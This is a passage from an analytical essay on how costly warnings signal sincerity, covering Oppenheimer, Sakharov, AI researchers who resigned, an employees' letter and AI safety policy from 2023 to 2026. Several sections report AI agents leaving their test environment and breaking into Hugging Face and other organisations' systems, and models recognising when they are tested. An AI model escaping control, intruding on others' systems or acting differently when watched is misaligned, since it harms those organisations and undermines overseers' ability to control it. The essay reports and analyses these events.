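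Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. A company that profits from seeming powerful would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. Now suppose the warning comes instead from an engineer who must give up most of her savings to speak. She would do so 10% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so the senator's estimate rises from 20% to about 71%.

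| | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's cheap warning | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Engineer's costly warning | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |

If a company that nearly always warns says nothing, the senator should worry much less. But he can learn almost nothing from the engineer's silence, because most people in her position would stay quiet whether or not they saw a danger. For the same reason, most AI researchers' staying in their jobs is poor evidence that they think the work is safe.

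Making a large sacrifice to give a warning shows that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose engineers like her come to believe in a danger 60% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. Her belief is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so even if the senator is certain that she is sincere, his estimate of the danger's probability should rise only from 20% to 33%. Ten independent warnings that required little sacrifice would raise it from 20% to about 94%, but ten colleagues who have all read the same internal report add little to what the first one told him.

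### How audiences judge a speaker's motives

Experiments suggest that people reason roughly this way. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

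People are worse at judging how much to discount advice. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When participants didn't know this, these advisers suggested about $20 on average, and the participants guessed about $17. When the advisers had to reveal it, they suggested about $24, and the participants guessed about $18. The participants allowed somewhat for the advisers' motive, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Revealing who pays an expert may therefore protect the public less than Bordelon's critics of AI fellowships hoped.

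An expert's conduct also affects whether people believe the warning. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) ran two large online surveys about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. Participants found the researcher much less credible if they read that he used a lot of energy himself. An AI researcher who calls the technology dangerous and keeps building it could expect a similar reaction.

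These experiments, like those of Zhang and Kotcher on scientists who endorse candidates or policies, test related questions. Their participants didn't judge an AI company's warning about its own product, so the results can't show how much voters discount what Anthropic or OpenAI tells them.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, weeks after news of the first Soviet nuclear test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, whom von Hippel describes as the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons policy, chaired the committee. All eight members who attended advised against it. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but nobody yet had a design that worked. The project would also use reactor capacity that could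 make plutonium for fission bombs.

They also objected on moral grounds, because a bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would be useful mainly for killing civilians. Oppenheimer and five others thought the United States should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the government to first invite other countries to renounce it too.

A crash programme would have brought nuclear physicists more money and work, so the advisers were arguing against their profession's interest. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue anyway. By most accounts he asked whether the Soviet Union could build such a bomb, heard that it could, and said the United States had no choice. He could reject the advice without doubting the advisers' honesty or physics, because his main concern was what Stalin would do. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who also had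 excellent credentials, were urging him to go ahead.

The advice did Oppenheimer little harm in 1949, since the government had asked for it and kept it secret, but it was later used against him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Kenneth Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition up to Groves in 1945, was now the commission's general manager and signed the list of charges. Most of them were about Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, but the last was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

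After hearings in April and May 1954, a three-man board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed 4–1 in June, a day before the clearance would have expired. The majority cited his associations and the lies he had told security officers during the war, and denied that his advice about the hydrogen bomb was a reason. Many scientists didn't believe that denial.

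In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the decision. She said the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules. Her order did not address whether his advice had been right.

If a speaker didn't expect to be punished, his punishment is no evidence that he was sincere. But the hearing showed other advisers how they could be punished for dissenting, which moved them from the first row of the example's table towards the second. A scientist who still objected would be more convincing, but fewer would object, and officials could learn less from the silence of the rest.

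### York and Sakharov

Herbert York was 30 when he became the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government had founded in 1952 largely to develop hydrogen bombs. He later ran research at the Pentagon. After he left government in 1961, he became one of the best-known critics of the arms race.

In his 1976 book *The Advisors*, York argued that Truman could safely have followed the committee's advice. The Soviet Union did not test a true multi-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. York thought the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet programme and still caught up quickly, and that in the meantime it would have had a large stock of fission bombs, including a 500-kiloton model that it tested in 1952.

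York's criticism did little harm to his career because he already had a secure university post, and President Carter later made him chief negotiator in talks on a complete test ban. He was credible mainly because he had worked on the weapons himself and was saying that his own laboratory's most important project had been unnecessary. People seldom invent a claim like that about their own work, although a former weapons designer can win admirers by repenting.

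Andrei Sakharov suffered far more for his warnings. In the 1950s he and the American chemist Linus Pauling both estimated that radioactive carbon from atmospheric nuclear tests would eventually harm millions of people. Pauling had not built bombs. Von Hippel writes that Pauling and his allies gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures against the tests in 1957, and that a Senate subcommittee later questioned Pauling about communist help. Although Sakharov had built bombs, he had no more success when he appealed to Khrushchev in 1961.

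In 1968 Sakharov let an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom circulate without permission, and *The New York Times* printed it that July. The Soviet government banned him from secret work, and in 1980 it exiled him to the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed for almost seven years. His essay is the clearest nuclear case of a builder showing sincerity by accepting personal risk, because he knew how the state treated dissidents. It persuaded many readers in the West, but Soviet leaders, who already knew he was sincere, thought he was naive.

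Sakharov returned to Moscow at the end of 1986. At a forum there the following February, he said that Gorbachev should agree to missile cuts without requiring American limits on SDI, which Sakharov expected to fail anyway. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that requirement for intermediate-range missiles. Other Soviet scientists had made similar arguments about SDI, so it is hard to say how much Sakharov contributed. He was more useful to Gorbachev, who was already looking for a way to reach an agreement, than he had been to Khrushchev.

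### Researchers who left AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Leaving was a small sacrifice, since he had already made his money and was old enough to retire, but it made him more credible because he no longer had an employer to protect. He had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people and now thought it could happen much sooner. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work.

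Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox revealed the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and he kept his. His refusal was still a strong signal because he expected to lose the money at the time.

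Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew the most attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

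He told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that he still had equity in OpenAI. He did not say publicly how much he had given up, and an experienced researcher of his age could probably find another well-paid job. He did make a sacrifice, but probably a smaller one than Kokotajlo had been ready to make.

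Coxon's post said that neither company was acting responsibly, but in the interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what would happen as competitive pressure grew. He also said that models recognise when they are being tested, a claim that outside researchers can check. His resignation is good evidence of what he and his colleagues believed, but it adds little evidence about whether they were right.

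Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed and leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's answer may be the more informative one, because he works on this problem and his admission embarrassed the company that pays him.

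### "Pacing the Frontier"

Coxon and Hubinger had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of several frontier developers published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They also wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" frontier development.

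The signers, who worked at AI companies, were asking for the means to slow AI development later. Stan (2026) made this clear in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but Gold wrote for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told *Fortune* that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

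On the first day, 1,134 people signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list, lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

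Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help the government and other companies develop the tools. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not replied when the story appeared.

Signing probably carried little risk for people at Anthropic and OpenAI, since they were agreeing with their employers. It may have been riskier at Google and Meta. The 267 people who signed anonymously, almost a quarter of the total, may have feared consequences if they gave their names, though some may just have wanted privacy.

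Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the letter, praised its wording because people could sign without accepting any particular view of how bad the risks were. That helped to gather signatures, but an outsider can learn less from each one. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signers had played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or large chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would start a joint statement with how much the bridge might improve commuting.

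The letter is strong evidence that worry about automated AI research had spread well beyond safety teams and across rival companies. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because many signers had seen the same research and the same recent attack.

### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delay

Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued their goal as a fanatical group. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take control of computers across the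 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

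Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Inviting evaluators in can hurt a company, because they can embarrass it or reveal a broken promise, but slowing down would hurt it much more. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

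Anthropic made a larger sacrifice that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

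Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The newsletter TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that the delay deserved little credit because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could tell when training began, and Anthropic alone would decide when it was safe to start. New versions of its products had come out in September and November. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although the newsletter conceded that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

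The same article contains some of the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed the training by more than a month and that safety measures could cost it revenue. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so this disclosure is more credible than the essay. The outside evaluators could also check later delays if Anthropic lets them publish the dates.

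A voluntary commitment is also worth less if the company can change it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety rules by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without a detailed definition of the fourth. Anthropic answered that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that the new policy included general thresholds for the fourth level.

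### Warnings as advertising

Sceptics say a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. The business site Quartz read an earlier warning by Amodei, from January 2026, as partly "a positioning statement". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that some people called the September essay a stunt before the share sale, while others complained that pacing was nowhere near enough. The suspicion is older than AI. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, reportedly said of Oppenheimer's guilt that people sometimes confess a sin to take credit for it.

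O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the letter, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew among the signers was sincere. He thinks critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if people in the industry really believed what they were saying. He can vouch only for his friends, but the record supports him on many of the leading figures. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon kept warning after they had left. Frightening the public also hurts the industry, as it did in the 2026 elections, when candidates won votes by attacking it.

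People can believe a warning and also profit from it, so sincerity alone does not establish their credibility. Wilson makes the same argument about Cold War advisers with ties to weapons contractors. A chief executive who thinks his technology is dangerous and world-changing will also find it easy to believe that his own company should lead the field.

### Rules that favour incumbents

Sceptics also repeat Andreessen's and Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, that developers want rules that keep competitors out. Audits and safety reports cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could ruin a start-up. Limits on the pace of development could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they take effect. China's *Global Times* similarly called Amodei's plan an attempt to protect an American monopoly.

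Some of Anthropic's positions fit the charge. In July 2026 it did not sign a letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and which compete with its own. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic published a separate statement three days later. In it, the company denied that it had ever sought to ban such models but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

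Some of Anthropic's other positions are hard to explain as regulatory capture. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic cites as good examples, apply their main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute how well this threshold protects them, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A company that wanted regulation for its own benefit would be more likely to ask for one weak national law that replaced state laws and protected it from lawsuits.

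Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. He also quoted a harsher critic, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but objected that they were building the technology anyway. Shapira argued that a company so worried about AI makes developing it seem acceptable for anybody when it keeps doing so itself. Amodei answered in November that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

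## AI safety's influence on governments, 2023–2026

Officials in London and Washington began to take the AI safety network seriously in 2023. Most of those in Washington stopped in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Some began again in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The network's main proposals, testing powerful models and making developers report dangers, changed little in those years, but its access to officials varied, as it had for the Soviet specialists Checkel studied.

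### ChatGPT and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried it within weeks. Officials needed a policy on a technology that few of them understood. Haas's causal chain begins with this kind of uncertainty.

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No company did. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signers.

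The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about licences or a pause could all sign. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, posted on LessWrong the same day, the organisers said they hoped to bring the danger further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. They largely succeeded. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy, but Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it publicly, saying his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

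Before the statement, the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to a meeting on May 4, and Altman had testified to the Senate on May 16. Officials wanted to meet these people mainly because ChatGPT was popular. The statement influenced what they talked about afterwards, so it reached the second level of influence, a place on the agenda.

### The Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a plan for light regulation of AI that said little about catastrophe. In May he met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. He also chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run a new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that April that companies must slow down the race to "God-like AI".

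The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They supported a scientific report on the risks, to be led by Bengio, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

Sunak wanted Britain to lead in technology after Brexit, and ChatGPT would probably have prompted him to hold an AI summit even without the network. But the network probably determined the summit's subject. Within eight months his government moved from favouring light regulation to focusing on catastrophic risk, and in between it brought in people like Hogarth, so this counts as a changed decision, the third level of influence. Bengio's report and the British testing institute also outlasted Sunak's government, but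 Sunak passed no law requiring companies to submit to tests.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the summit. It was the longest executive order ever, according to a Brookings count cited by the online magazine Pirate Wires. Much of it dealt with discrimination, privacy, jobs and visas for skilled workers. Section 4 covered the dangers that most worried the network. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computation.

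The best evidence of the network's part in the order comes from a critic, the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter to RAND, the committee wrote that RAND had admitted helping the White House draft the order. It cited Politico's report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, and said the order includes all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

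The letter was meant to discredit RAND, but RAND's admission supports the letter's main claim. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence, since RAND's official may have been recommending steps he knew the White House was considering. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, had come from outside government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He replied in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

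Biden would have issued some order on AI even without RAND. His staff had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 and had collected voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. So the network mostly supplied the text for an order Biden already wanted. The reporting rule is harder to explain without the network, because civil rights groups and unions had been asking for other things.

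### SB 1047

The network had its clearest effect on the text of legislation in California. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as one of its sponsors. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quotes the center's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as saying that the center set up this arm partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for help. It also quotes another critic's claim that the center and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name". Nobody seriously disputes that the center had a large part in writing it.

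The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to switch the model off, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

Hinton, Bengio, Musk, the actors' union and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported California's SB 1047. Supporters argued that the largest developers had already promised most of what the bill required at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that a law would hold all of them to those promises. They also argued that suing a company after a catastrophe would be too late for the victims.

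OpenAI, Google, Meta and Marc Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. So did the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, since the maker of a general tool cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Li feared the bill would harm open models, because a developer cannot supervise a model that anyone can download and alter. Other opponents thought the bill responded to science fiction and wanted one that addressed existing harms.

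Wiener partly addressed the objection about open models by amending the bill so that developers would not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. In August he also dropped a planned state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, which Anthropic had requested. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Ng's objection was harder to address because the bill's supporters feared dangers that come from a model's abilities, whatever use its developer intends.

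Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because a small model might be as dangerous as an expensive one. He also said it took no account of whether people used a model in a risky setting.

From the New World attributes the network's early success to a "political vacuum" in which policymakers wanted advice on AI and almost no one but safety groups offered it. On the newsletter's account, academics and companies had little reason to lobby until a bill threatened them. This is exaggerated, since more than 150 people from industry, universities, unions and civil rights groups attended the Senate's forums on AI from the autumn of 2023. But the explanation fits Cross's finding that experts do better when their competitors are disorganised, and SB 1047 gave the competitors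 a reason to organise. The network had written the bill and got it through the legislature, but it did not become law.

### Washington and Paris in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, after it had lasted less than fifteen months. He could do this without a vote, and the companies did not want to defend the reporting rule. Transformer cites the revocation as evidence that the network's gains through insiders were fragile.

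On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best and had apparently cost far less to train. American officials had assumed the United States had a comfortable lead. Now they had a concrete reason to believe that any delay would help China.

The third international summit took place in Paris three weeks later. Its French hosts dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit, where they announced large investments. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The final declaration hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Bengio's report, which the Bletchley governments had commissioned, had come out the month before and received little attention at the summit.

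Some people in the network began to say "AI security" instead of "AI safety", a change Republicans liked. The policy writer Anton Leicht warned that this would work only briefly, because members of Congress would notice that the new security experts sounded just like the previous year's safety experts and would ask what the difference was.

Export controls on advanced chips seemed to suit the new mood better, because both the network and the opponents of China favoured them. But Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Competition with China had given the network new allies, but they had less influence over Trump than Nvidia, which had a great deal of money at stake.

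The White House also worked against Republicans who wanted safety rules. Doug Fiefia's safety bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not pass. Fiefia's position does not seem to have hurt him with voters, since in June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

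### The laws that survived

An American election could not undo the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021 with rules for risky uses, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT had no single use, so legislators added duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, test their models and report serious incidents. Transformer credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with promoting the requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The EU already wanted a law and extended it to general-purpose models because of ChatGPT, so the network's contribution was again to the text. The EU later delayed other parts of the Act but kept these duties.

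After vetoing California's SB 1047, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts that included Li, who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 they recommended more openness from developers and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating weaker terms that resembled those of SB 53.

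| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offence |

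A large developer can easily pay these fines, and the leading ones were already publishing safety plans. But SB 53 requires developers to follow their published plans or change them openly, whereas they could drop a voluntary promise.

Haas advised comparing places where experts were active with places where they were not. In 2025 most states that passed AI laws covered subjects such as faked sexual images, chatbots and their own agencies' use of AI. California and New York, where safety groups had helped to write or promote bills, passed laws about catastrophes. Both are also large Democratic states with many technology companies, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Newsom had rejected one such bill and the industry pressed him to reject the next, SB 53, and it is hard to see who besides the safety groups would have brought him a second. SB 53 is therefore the network's best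 claim to the fourth level, a law that lasts.

The network's technical terms also remained in use. According to Broadband Breakfast, both Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act in Congress apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and a few went to the industry. Less senior people stayed, including the fellows in congressional offices of both parties and the staff of the government's testing centre. They could not make policy in 2025, but they were still there when officials wanted advice again.

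### The incidents of 2026

Trump's policy had begun to shift before the summer's incidents. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), he ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of what new models could do in cyberattacks.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had left their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic announced that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests. The network had long predicted that AI systems might pursue a goal in ways their developers had not authorised. This had now happened to a well-known company, and officials could no longer dismiss it as a thought experiment. But the incidents did not show that AI would cause a catastrophe, and in both cases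 people had set up the tests badly.

Members of Congress responded within two days. On July 23 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The FRONTIER Act followed the same day. Its sponsors had published a draft in June, so they had a proposal ready when the policy window opened, as Kingdon recommends.

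Lieu's bill looks more hurried. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill, as introduced, applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

In August METR and Redwood Research, two testing groups in the network, published an independent investigation of the attack, with OpenAI's cooperation. Few other organisations had the staff to do it. Explaining what had happened corresponds to the interpretation stage in Haas's chain.

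Access to politicians improved further in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI as saying that he had arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and that about six members of Congress came through the room, asking questions such as how much time was left. Soon afterwards a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. The five witnesses included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Daniel Kokotajlo and the president of METR. According to one sympathetic spectator, a senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself.

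Critics suspected a plot. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* describes a "premeditated effort" to use the attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. The Review, a conservative student newspaper, identifies real connections. Two non-profits with ties to the movement helped organise the letter, and Anthropic is a leading source of campaign money for both Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor. These connections show that the network was organised and used its opportunity, as most lobbies would, but not that it created the opportunity, since effective altruists had no part in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

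The case of Greg Casar, the House progressive leader who sponsored a ban on superintelligence, is better evidence of persuasion. According to Mowshowitz, Casar was already worried before the attack because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The incidents then gave him a reason to act and made colleagues willing to listen.

The rest of Congress moved slowly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would have given developers a legal duty of care, let the government stop a release, and overridden state laws. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and Trump still opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*,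 judged that Congress had almost no time left to act before the November elections.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four things:

- controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them from getting into other systems;
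- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside evaluator to check them again;
- a committee of independent board members to receive the reports.

The one-page accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government will not appoint the auditors and that there is no common method of testing. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor.

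SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have given outside auditors a firmer legal basis by having the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, which would have given them a financial reason to satisfy an auditor they had not simply picked themselves.

Most of the accord's contents came from the network and the companies close to it. METR's whole business was outside evaluation, and Amodei had proposed a stronger version of it seventeen days earlier. But Trump and the companies had their own reasons to sign. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Senators were drafting a bill, and an election was five weeks away. A voluntary pledge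 let everyone involved say that they had acted, and politicians could use the text the network had supplied to avoid passing a law.

The accord may still be somewhat useful to supporters of a law. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that signed it will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are unworkable.

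### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in AI. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that David Sacks and Jensen Huang continued to advise the president. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, one of three people leading the force with Clayton, had called effective altruism "dangerous" a few weeks earlier.

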